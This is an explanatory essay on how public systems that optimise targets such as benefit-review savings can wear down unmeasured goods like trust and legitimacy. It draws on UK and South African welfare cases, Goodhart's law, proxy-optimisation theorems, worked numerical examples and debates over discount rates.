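# Specifying objectives for public systems that account for slow, unmeasured social harms

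## Optimised public systems, slow harms and legitimacy

An optimised public system is a public service in which software, or managers with targets, make decisions to raise a stated measure, such as money recovered, crimes cleared up or exams passed. Governments ran services this way long before they had machine learning, and many now let a model make some of the decisions. These services often improve their measure, but they can do so for years while eroding things that nobody records: people's trust in the agency, their willingness to cooperate with it, and their sense that it has good reasons for its decisions.

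South Africa runs a very large system of this kind. Its Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people without income, and software vets applicants by checking their bank accounts and government records, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the High Court in Pretoria struck down several of the grant's regulations in January 2025, including those that authorised the automated checks, and that the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard the government's appeal in August 2026, had not ruled by 25 November.

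Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Even so, the test is a change from December 2024, when a minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these reviews.

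### Objectives, proxies and what they leave out

The objective of such a system is the quantity that its operators set it to raise or lower. Britain's is stated in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 22 October 2026 in which the minister Lilian Greenwood said the department had committed to £14.6 billion of gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31, and listed the reviews among the means. Greenwood also said that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That is compatible with the test, because a Targeted Case Review, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes it, checks whether a payment is correct and may find that the claimant gets too little. The model presumably scores claims by how likely they are to be wrong, but the programme's target is a sum of money.

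A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. People want benefit reviews to ensure, roughly, that claimants get the right amount without much fuss, and pounds saved is a proxy for that. The early figures suggest that the two may be diverging. The National Audit Office (NAO) audits central government, and its *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the department had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £505 a review. Savings were 11% higher than expected, but the share of reviewed claims found to be incorrect was lower than expected, so more of the reviews than planned fell on people whose claims were right. Meanwhile, the savings target grew from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030.

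Those same figures are a decent argument for the model. If it picks out incorrect claims more accurately than the present method, fewer people should go through a review for nothing. That depends on whether the department keeps its savings target and reviews fewer people, or keeps reviewing as many people and saves more.

South Africa's objective is harder to identify. Officially, the software identifies people with no income. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the automated decision as final. Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients, from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, to the new process. The government itself had put the target group at about 18.3 million, and the number of recipients has since recovered to about 8 million. The government also cut the grant's budget by billions of rands. The High Court judge concluded that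 the design had an "ulterior purpose" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*). The government's appeal rests partly on cost. The Treasury has warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Outsiders often have to infer what a system is really optimising for from what it does, and people with different stakes in it will reach different conclusions.

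An unmeasured attribute is something people value that the objective does not include. A side effect is a change that the system causes in something its objective does not include. Side effects can be good, and an unmeasured attribute can go years without changing, so neither term implies harm.

One British benefit claimant's experience shows how a savings figure can leave out harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old it calls Jane. A review that ended in July 2025 left her with nearly £2,000 to repay, which presumably counts towards savings. The Department for Work and Pensions began another review within three months, although it should leave at least six, and later restarted it despite a warning from Jane's doctor that the reviews were damaging her mental health. The Independent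 Case Examiner, which handles complaints the department has failed to resolve, has twice found in Jane's favour. "I don't trust them," she told the news service. The savings figure would be the same without her distress, complaints or distrust. A single case cannot show how common such distress is.

A slow harm is damage that builds up over years and is too small or scattered to notice in any single decision. For example, a hundred thousand claimants might each come away from a review slightly less willing to report a change in their circumstances. The department depends on those reports, but no individual file would show anything odd. Jane's distress is not a slow harm, because anyone who opened the file could have found the doctor's warning in it.

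Metrics miss harms like that for several reasons, which are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. One reason is that some harms come late. A claimant who learns in 2026 that contact with the department brings trouble may not report a new lodger in 2029, and by then nobody will connect the two events. Managers who want to account for such a harm have to rely on a forecast before they can check it.

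Other harms are immediate but spread thinly over many people. Suppose each of those 1.15 million reviews took the claimant three hours of finding bank statements and waiting on the phone. Hardly anyone complains about losing three hours, but the total is 3.45 million hours, or about two thousand people working full-time for a year. This harm is straightforward to measure if someone thinks it is worth adding up.

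Then there are harms with no agreed measure. Auditors can define an overpayment to the penny, but they have no unit for humiliation, or for the feeling that an official decided without a reason. The examiner's findings for Jane came with payments of £250 and £100, and nobody would take those sums for a measurement of what Jane went through. Better data will not settle the matter, because people first have to agree on what they are trying to count. (A harm can also be easy to define and still leave no record. One of South Africa's appeal judges, Damons reported, questioned the demand for an online application from people too poor to own a phone. A person who never manages to apply never appears as a refusal.)

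Loss of trust tends to build up late and a little in each person, and researchers still argue about how to measure it.

### Legitimacy, trust and legality

Much of what slow harms damage is called legitimacy, an institution's standing as rightful. The word has two senses. In the descriptive sense, an institution is legitimate to the extent that people accept it as rightful. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber asked why people obey when nobody is forcing them. He thought habit and self-interest explain some of it, but that a stable order also needs people to believe it has a right to command. Weber traced this belief to tradition, a leader's personal charisma, or legality. A benefits agency depends almost entirely on legality, meaning that its officials hold their posts and make their decisions under properly enacted rules.

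In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate only if it is justified, whatever people think of it. An agency can be accepted only because it hides its mistakes well, or be unpopular even though it treats everyone properly.

The political theorist David Beetham thought that Weber had left too much to opinion, since a government could manufacture legitimacy through effective publicity if belief were all it required. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people could justify it by the beliefs they hold, not simply when they believe it is legitimate. The powerful must follow established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must support those rules, and the ruled must show consent through their actions. This test is stricter than Weber's and more useful for diagnosis. Even if the Supreme Court of Appeal found all of South Africa's grant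 regulations lawful, a relief grant for the destitute that many destitute people cannot apply for would still be hard to defend by any widely shared idea of what such a grant is for.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan follow the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in distinguishing decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent from decisions that are arbitrary because they lack a good reason. Software is good at making decisions consistent, but it cannot supply a missing reason. Gaffley notes that South Africa's system took any bank deposit as a sign of income, although the money might be a short loan or belong to somebody else. Applying that rule to every applicant makes the decisions consistent, but the rule still lacks a good reason. The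 textbook also puts legitimacy before the more familiar concern about bias between groups, because equal error rates achieve little if the institution should not be deciding this way at all.

In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), the political scientist David Easton separated specific support, which people give in return for particular results they like, from diffuse support, which they give to the institution itself. Diffuse support is a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that lets people put up with decisions they dislike. It can decline for a long time before it is too low to do this, so a loss of legitimacy may be slow to show. A satisfaction survey after each decision mostly measures specific support, so an agency could see steady scores while diffuse support falls.

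But the two are hard to tell apart in real data. In 1974 the political scientists Arthur Miller and Jack Citrin argued over the decline in Americans' trust in government. Miller saw people turning away from the political system, while Citrin thought much of the decline was dislike of whoever held office. A benefits agency that added a trust question to a survey would face the same argument about its own results.

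The psychologist Tom Tyler found evidence that people are more likely to obey the law when they see the authorities as legitimate. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on whether they had won. They judged fairness by whether they had a chance to speak and whether the official seemed neutral and treated them with respect. If this is right, an agency that recovers money through procedures people find unfair loses some voluntary compliance and will later have to replace it with enforcement.

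Tyler's account is plausible but may not be right. Tyler relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and people who are inclined to obey may also be inclined to think well of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found that perceptions of fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance were consistently correlated across studies, but that nobody had yet established that fairer treatment causes more compliance.

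For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a Universal Credit review. The interviews raised significant questions about how the scheme can keep its process fair, but 22 people are too few to show how often it goes wrong. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups who brought the case in South Africa told the appeal court that the databases had a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion and that 99% of appeals were rejected. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit. But if anything like a third of exclusions are wrong and appeals succeed in only one case in a hundred, the appeal process is not correcting the errors, unless the people wrongly excluded hardly ever appeal.

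Trust differs from legitimacy, though Tyler's survey questions partly combined them. Trusting an agency means expecting it to act competently and in good faith, while regarding it as legitimate means accepting that it has the right to decide. Many people accept that the tax office is entitled to tax them but expect it to get their bill wrong. Jane no longer trusts the department but has kept taking complaints to the official examiner. Legality is a third matter, which courts settle. A lawful scheme can lose everyone's trust, and Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering benefit payments, ran for years without a legal basis.

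Politicians mostly talk about trust, and treat it as a means to an end. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, as saying of the DWP's fraud algorithms that "without the public's trust, government is doomed to fail in this area". He may well be right, but an agency could take his remark as advice to improve its publicity.

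### Where the problem was first described

The worry about targets goes back to about 1975, when Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about British monetary policy. The authorities had tried to guide policy using statistical relationships that looked steady in past data. Goodhart remarked that such regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

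The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the pupils the test items.

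Campbell's statement describes two separate failures, and the second, less famous one matters most for slow harms. The first is that the measure becomes unreliable, as in Texarkana, where scores rose but no longer reflected what pupils knew. The second is that the activity being measured suffers, which can happen even if the measure stays accurate. Britain's £581 million could be correct to the last pound and claimants could still be less willing to deal with the department than before, which an audit of the figure would not detect.

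AI researchers have also described this second failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. Its designers gave it an objective that covered only one part of the room, which implied indifference to everything else in it. Later researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, optimising an incomplete objective hard enough reduces the attributes it omits. The analogy with public services is imperfect because a benefits office deals with people, who notice how it treats them and may tell it less next time.

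## Why optimisation runs down what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave the proof about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They had in mind software such as the systems that rank social media posts, but their mathematics doesn't depend on a computer making the choices, so it applies just as well to a manager with a target.

### The model

In the model, people value L different attributes of a service. Each attribute is a number with a minimum value. Total value, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A second function, C, gives the resources that each combination of attributes uses. Resources are limited, so only combinations within the limit are possible. C also rises with every attribute, since more care and more speed, for example, both take staff time.

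The operators cannot write down everything that people value, so they give the system a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The system then gradually moves the service from its current state towards the highest proxy score that the resources allow. In the model, the service eventually reaches that score, and it can take almost any route there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that optimises advertising revenue and engagement, which reduces the variety of its content and the well-being of its community. Their numbers can also be applied to an invented public agency that decides claims. People value four things about the agency: savings, speed, care with unusual cases, and trust. Each gets a score of zero or more, and total value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so each further point uses more of the 100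 units than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

The best the agency can do is 5 on everything, for a total of 20. Suppose it starts with 2 for savings, 2 for speed, 6 for care and 6 for trust, which makes 16 and uses only 80 of the 100 units. Its managers think it is slow and wasteful, with some justification, and set it to maximise savings plus speed. This is one route it could take:

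| Stage | Savings | Speed | Care | Trust | Measured score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best point | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Back to the starting total | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

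The managers are right for the first half of the route. The early gains use spare resources and take nothing from care or trust. The next gains draw resources away from care and trust, but are still worthwhile because a unit of resource adds more to a savings score of 4 than it takes from a trust score of 6. Overoptimisation begins once total value reaches 20, after which further gains in the proxy lower the total of what people value. The agency ends at 14.14, below where it started. Most of the damage comes very late, when the last 0.14 points of measured improvement remove 2 points of care and trust. Anyone who saw only the measured score would see it improve in every row.

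### Theorem 1 and its proof

By Theorem 1, every unmeasured attribute is at its floor in any state where the process settles. The two zeros in the last row are an example.

Suppose the process settled while trust was still above its floor. Lowering trust slightly would free some resources, because C rises with every attribute, and would leave the proxy score unchanged. The agency could then raise the score by spending those resources on savings. The original state therefore did not have the highest score, so the process could not have settled there. For example, when the agency is at 7, 7, 1, 1, cutting trust from 1 to 0.5 frees 0.75 units, enough to raise savings to about 7.05. The agency makes this cut even though total value falls by about 0.45, because it considers only the proxy score.

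Theorem 1 does not show that the end state is worse than the start. An agency that began with 3 on everything, a total of 12, would also finish at 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0, a total of about 14. Nobody would trust it by the end, but it was poor at everything when it started.

### Theorem 2 and compactness

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss is certain. For any level of total value u, however low, the set of combinations that are within the resource limit and worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps changing the service in one direction will eventually reach something impossible or worth less than u. If this condition holds and an unmeasured attribute has a low enough floor, optimising any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings total value down to u or lower. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

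The proof extends the previous one. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can slightly lower an unmeasured attribute, if it is above its floor, and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. This new state scores higher than any state worth at least u, so a system that reaches the highest possible score must end in a state worth less than u.

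Compactness fails when a trade-off stays worthwhile for ever. If a unit of resource always produced one point of savings or one point of care, and people always valued savings twice as much, an agency could cut care indefinitely and the total would keep rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this cannot happen, given some technical conditions, if each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less value as the attribute grows, and eventually almost none. Such diminishing returns seem a safe assumption for most public services, where a tenth check of the same claim will find much less than the first.

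The requirement about floors is harder to accept. The philosopher Sven Neth objects to it in a paper on the model, *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Theorem 2 establishes that optimisation would be disastrous if some attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it cannot. Compactness also excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although a service can surely suffer from overoptimisation even if there is a limit to how bad it can get. (The four-attribute agency has floors of zero, so its loss follows from the arithmetic and not from Theorem 2.)

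Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves the service worse than it was. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The four-attribute agency fails it, because an agency with no trust and about 5.8 on each of the other three attributes would total 17.3, more than the initial 16. Optimising the proxy still leaves the agency worse off.

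Actual Balance has a practical advantage over compactness because it needs only a ranking of states, not numerical scores. Someone who thinks it absurd to score trust out of ten can still say whether they prefer the agency they have to one that is as fast and thrifty as imaginable but that nobody trusts.

### The economists' version

Economists had worked out something similar about employees decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure some of the output. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can tie pay only to the tasks it can measure. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to speak and write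 well.

Suppose that the tests measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly, and that teachers do some higher-order teaching without being paid extra for it. The best bonus for each unit of basic-skills teaching is then

bonus = B₁ − D × B₂

where B₁ is the worth of one more unit of basic-skills teaching, B₂ is the worth of one more unit of higher-order teaching, and D is the amount of higher-order teaching that a teacher drops for each extra unit of basic skills. In other words, the bonus should equal the worth of what it brings in minus the worth of what it displaces. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of the other, the best bonus is 0.5. If the displacement is large enough, the best bonus is zero or even negative, although basic skills are valuable and the test is accurate. Errors in the test lower the bonus further, because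 teachers dislike having their pay depend on luck.

D can also be negative, when teaching the basics makes the rest of the job easier. Stronger incentives are then better for both tasks, and the best bonus in the example rises above 1. For this to happen, one task must make the other easier for the person doing the work. It is not enough that pupils benefit more from having both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result from the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. The builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and can spend each hour on either speed or care. The best contract then has no bonus. Even the smallest bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend every hour on speed, whereas a builder on a flat fee is willing to divide the hours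 as the owner asks.

That conclusion relies on the builder's willingness to do decent work for a flat fee. Many officials have the same willingness, and a caseworker without a target may well spend an extra hour on an unusual claim. A scoring model has no such willingness. An agency that hands caseworkers' decisions to a model could therefore lose care it never measured or paid for, and might not know it had been getting.

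Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers can do better by giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. A benefits agency could set targets for the staff who handle routine claims and none for a team that handles unusual ones. Somebody would still have to decide which claims are unusual, and if the staff with targets made that decision, they would be tempted to pass on any claim that would take a long time.

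### Four ways a proxy fails

In the models so far, the measure stays accurate. Proxies can also fail because they stop tracking what they stand for, as the test scores in Texarkana did. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Selecting the highest scores on an imperfect measure also selects for errors in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Similarly, the claims that a fraud model scores highest include some that are suspicious and some that are overrated by chance. If the errors vary as much as the true risk does, and both follow bell curves, claims that score 4 points above average are, on average, only 2 points above it in true risk. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can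 avoid this. Regressional failure does limited damage on its own, because the highest-scoring claims are still riskier than the rest.

In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. An agency that cuts its decision time from ten weeks to six may well be serving people better, but its records from that period contain little evidence about what would happen if it cut the time to a day.

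Causal failure occurs when acting on a measure breaks its connection with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which raises their scores on two tests but makes each score a worse predictor of the other. Similarly, an agency might notice that offices with few complaints tend to treat people well, and then make it harder to complain.

Adversarial failure requires other people with aims of their own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect the bounty. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a better-documented case from 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to questions on a state test to improve her performance rating.

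The four-attribute agency's scores are exact, and nobody falsifies them. Its failure is closest to the extremal kind, since the measured score and total value rise together until the score reaches 10 and then diverge. Better data and tighter controls would not stop it from shifting resources out of care and trust, though they would help an agency with noisy or falsified figures.

### Objectives that include everything

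An objective that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Optimising one leads to the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one goal means worsening another. This rules out pure waste, but they also proved that for any point on the front, including the worst, some objective of this type leads to it. In their example, a system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but still ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who are not satisfied at all.

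The four-attribute agency gives an idea of the sizes involved. The worst points on its front have 10 on one attribute and nothing on the others, for a total of 10. An objective that counts savings a hundred times as heavily as each of the others ends near such a point, with a total of about 10.3, which is worse than leaving care and trust out altogether. But an objective that counts savings and speed twice as heavily as care and trust, which is also wrong, ends at roughly 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2, for a total of about 19. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic objectives exist and not that anyone is likely to choose one. In this example, getting the weights moderately wrong costs much less than omitting two attributes. (The agency would first need some way of measuring care and trust, of course.)

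Their paper also warns about incomplete testing, using the example of a system that controls two railway switches. The system scores three of the four possible switch combinations exactly as its operators do, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Operators who tested only the first three would find perfect agreement, and the system would then choose the combination that causes the crash.

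### Where the argument stops working

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* presents the pressure that drives proxies away from goals as a single phenomenon across social, biological and artificial systems. It may be one phenomenon, but its effects vary greatly: pushing too hard on a measure may fail to advance the goal, or may set it back. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are.

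Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign case. When the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the order among the top scorers becomes almost meaningless. In another case they constructed, huge gaps are fairly common and tend to accompany low true values, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. A fraud model with ordinary noise might resemble the benign case. But if its data occasionally attach one person's earnings to somebody else's claim, creating a huge apparent overpayment, the top of the list could consist mostly of such mistakes. These results help in deciding how far to trust a ranking of claims. They are less relevant to the loss of care and trust in the four-attribute agency, which comes from moving resources, not from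 measurement error.

The argument about resources has its own weakness, because it only works if the attributes compete. Suppose the agency saves money mainly because claimants tell it when their circumstances change, and works fast mainly because carefully handled cases do not come back as appeals. In the extreme case, savings can never exceed trust and speed can never exceed care. An agency that maximises savings plus speed then reaches 5 on all four attributes, the best point available, even though its objective is just as incomplete as before. The proof of Theorem 1 fails at the step where lowering trust allows more savings. If the connection is looser, so that savings can reach twice the level of trust and speed twice the level of care, the agency still finishes with a total of about 19, above its starting 16.

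How closely real agencies resemble this is an empirical question. If fair treatment makes people cooperate, as Tyler's interviews suggest but do not prove, savings depend partly on trust. But if lost trust takes years to reduce savings, that dependence does little to stop an agency judged on this year's savings from eroding trust.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the system controls everything that affects the outcome. In practice, courts, complaints bodies and stubborn staff may keep care above its floor, whatever the target. Neth accepts that this lack of control might prevent the worst, but thinks it would be unwise to count on it.

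Most agencies never optimise anything to its limit, and the theorems describe where the process ends but not how long it takes. On the route in the table, an agency that stopped at a measured score of 14, which is 99% of the maximum, would have lost nothing compared with its starting point, and one that stopped at 10 would have done as well as possible. That large margin for error depends on the agency using up its spare resources before it cuts trust, and nothing in the objective makes it do so. If it moved straight from 2, 2, 6, 6 to 3, 3, 6, 0, its measured score would rise by 2 while total value fell from 16 to 12, and stopping after that move would be too late to prevent the loss.

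Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the unmeasured attributes steady or revising the objective as the service changes. Neth thinks stopping when things get worse is a plausible remedy for public policy, but someone has to notice the decline and work out whether the optimisation is to blame, and a law or a budget may keep the programme going anyway. Britain has raised its target for savings from benefit reviews, and nobody knows which row of the table the department is in. The larger target may do people good if the department still has plenty of waste to cut, but the extra reviews will make the service worse if it is past the best point. Reported savings could rise in either case.

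## How harm builds up over years while measured results improve

The example of the four-attribute agency did not include time, so a second example follows a benefits agency over a period of years. The agency and its numbers are invented, and the numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The benefits-review example

Each year the agency sets a review intensity, x, between 0 (no reviews) and 1 (as many as it can manage). Reviews save 20x − 10x² million a year, so the first reviews bring in much more than the last. Trust among claimants, T, is a percentage that starts at 80 and follows this rule:

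T(next) = T + 0.1(80 − T) − 4x

The middle term is recovery. Each year trust regains a tenth of the distance back to 80, perhaps because people forget, or because new claimants replace those who had a bad experience. The last term is the damage from that year's reviews. Each point of trust is worth 0.4 million a year, because claimants who trust the agency report changes promptly and answer its letters. That money doesn't appear in the accounts, which have no line for avoided errors.

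Managers with a savings target choose x = 1, which saves the maximum of 10 million a year. The table compares that choice with doing no reviews, with money in millions.

| Year | Reported savings | Trust (%) | Cooperation lost | True balance for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 76.0 | 1.6 | +8.4 | +8.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 63.6 | 6.6 | +3.4 | +29.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 55.5 | 9.8 | +0.2 | +34.2 |
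| 10 | 10 | 53.9 | 10.4 | −0.4 | +33.8 |
| 21 | 10 | 44.4 | 14.2 | −4.2 | +2.2 |
| 22 | 10 | 43.9 | 14.4 | −4.4 | −2.2 |
| Long run | 10 | 40.0 | 16.0 | −6.0 | falls by 6 a year |

The agency's managers see only the second column, but the true balance turns negative in year 10 and the running total turns negative in year 22. In the long run the agency produces 26 million a year in total value (10 million in savings and 16 million in cooperation), compared with 32 million if it had never reviewed anyone.

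Every year of full reviews eventually costs more than it saves, including the first nine, when the agency's running total is still rising. One year of full reviews saves 10 million and lowers trust by 4 points. That drop costs 1.6 million in the first year, 1.44 million in the second because a tenth of the damage has healed, and so on, for a total of 16 million. It takes ten years for these costs to exceed the 10 million saved. If the agency ended all reviews after year nine, when its running total peaks at 34 million, the trust already lost would still cost it 88 million in lost cooperation over the following years.

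Real agencies usually move toward a target gradually, which makes the harm harder to notice. If the managers raise x by 0.1 a year, reported savings grow every year for ten years, from 1.9 million to 10 million. Trust never falls by more than 2.6 points in a year, a drop that an ordinary survey could easily miss. The true balance peaks in year six, though reported savings keep rising for four more years, and it turns negative in year 15.

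Some reviewing is still worthwhile, since long-run value is highest at x = 0.2, where it reaches 32.4 million, slightly more than with no reviews. But raising x from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 million a year to savings and eventually removes cooperation worth 1.6 million a year. Giving trust a weight in the objective, or setting a minimum level for it, could stop the agency before that point.

### Discounting

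The running total counts a pound lost in year 22 the same as a pound saved today. Governments usually apply a discount rate, which makes gains and losses count for less the further in the future they fall. To find the present value of an amount t years away, they divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. A loss of £1 million in ten years counts as about £744,000 today at 3%, and about £508,000 at 7%.

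Discounting favours heavy reviewing, because the savings come at once and most of the costs come later. Over an unlimited future, x = 1 beats x = 0 at any discount rate above about 7.1%, even though the calculation includes the full value of trust. At about 7.1%, the 16 million of losses that follow a year of full reviews have a present value of 10 million, equal to the year's savings.

Governments use discount rates both above and below that threshold. Britain's headline rate was 3.5% until the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut to 3% in the Budget (University of York, 5 November 2026). The cut followed *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the Treasury had commissioned from the economists Freeman and Groom (2026). Full reviews would leave the invented agency 65 million worse off than no reviews at a rate of 3.5%, and 89 million worse off at 3%.

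American discount rates have changed more. In 2023, the Biden administration's guidance on regulations, Circular A-4, replaced rates of 7% and 3% with a single rate of 2%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. The budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, Vought (2025) reinstated the 1992 version of the separate guidance on federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. *Circular A-4* (2025) describes the 7% rate as an estimate of the return to capital. The White House's regulatory office, OIRA, uses this rate in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* to make the costs and savings of different rules comparable.

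At a discount rate of 7%, the invented agency's full reviews still produce a net loss, but it is only 1 million over all future years, and the discounted running total doesn't turn negative until year 66, compared with year 27 at 3%. No official will wait 66 years to find out that a programme was a slight mistake. Some governments use higher rates and would not consider it a mistake at all. The rates used for choosing projects range from 3% to 15% across countries and international institutions, according to somewhat older figures from the Global Infrastructure Hub.

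Whether any of these rates suits a loss of trust depends on what the rate is for. Freeman and Groom set out how the Treasury built up its 3.5%, using a formula known as the Ramsey Rule:

r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is 0.5%, for simply preferring things sooner. The term μg is 2%, because the Treasury expected people to be richer later, when an extra pound would mean less to them. L is 1%, for the risk of catastrophe. The new 3% instead combines a 2% rate for benefits that carry no risk with 1% for the risk that a typical project's benefits rise and fall with the economy.

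Future claimants being richer is a decent reason to count a future pound for less, but not obviously a reason to count their trust for less. The Treasury accepted a similar argument about health, which had its own rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would rather keep one rate for everything and let the monetary value of health grow each year as incomes do. If the example treats trust the same way, with a point worth 0.4 million in the first year and 1.5% more each year after that, the discount rate below which full reviews do worse than no reviews rises from 7.1% to about 11.8%. So an official who thinks the agency undervalues trust would do better to argue about the monetary value it gives trust than about the discount rate.

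A high discount rate can justify a great deal of reviewing in this example, but full reviews (x = 1) are the best choice only if the manager leaves trust out altogether. Full reviews can be better than none (x = 0) without being the best choice. At a discount rate of 7.1%, where the two tie, x = 0.5 is better than either. Even a manager who cared only about the first year would stop at x = 0.92, as long as they counted the trust lost in that year.

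A savings target is cruder than any discount rate because it gives no weight to anything that happens after it expires. Britain's current target for fraud, error and debt runs to the end of 2030–31. The invented agency's running total after five years of full reviews is a gain of 29 million.

Freeman and Groom recommend that projects affecting several generations also report undiscounted net benefits for each year, so that people can debate fairness separately. This seems good practice for shorter programmes too, because a single discounted total can't distinguish a small steady loss from a large gain followed by a larger loss.

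### Rules that change the people they apply to

So far the harm has had no effect on the agency's own figures. A real agency would probably have a feedback loop, in which its decisions change the people or data that its later decisions depend on. Claimants who stop reporting changes will have more mistakes in their claims, and reviewers will then find more to recover, so a loss of trust could increase reported savings.

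Feedback can also undermine a rule meant to help people. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied a bank that lends to two groups, one with lower credit scores on average. Many researchers had proposed fairness rules for such decisions, but they usually tested them on the day of the decision. Liu and colleagues examined how the scores changed afterwards.

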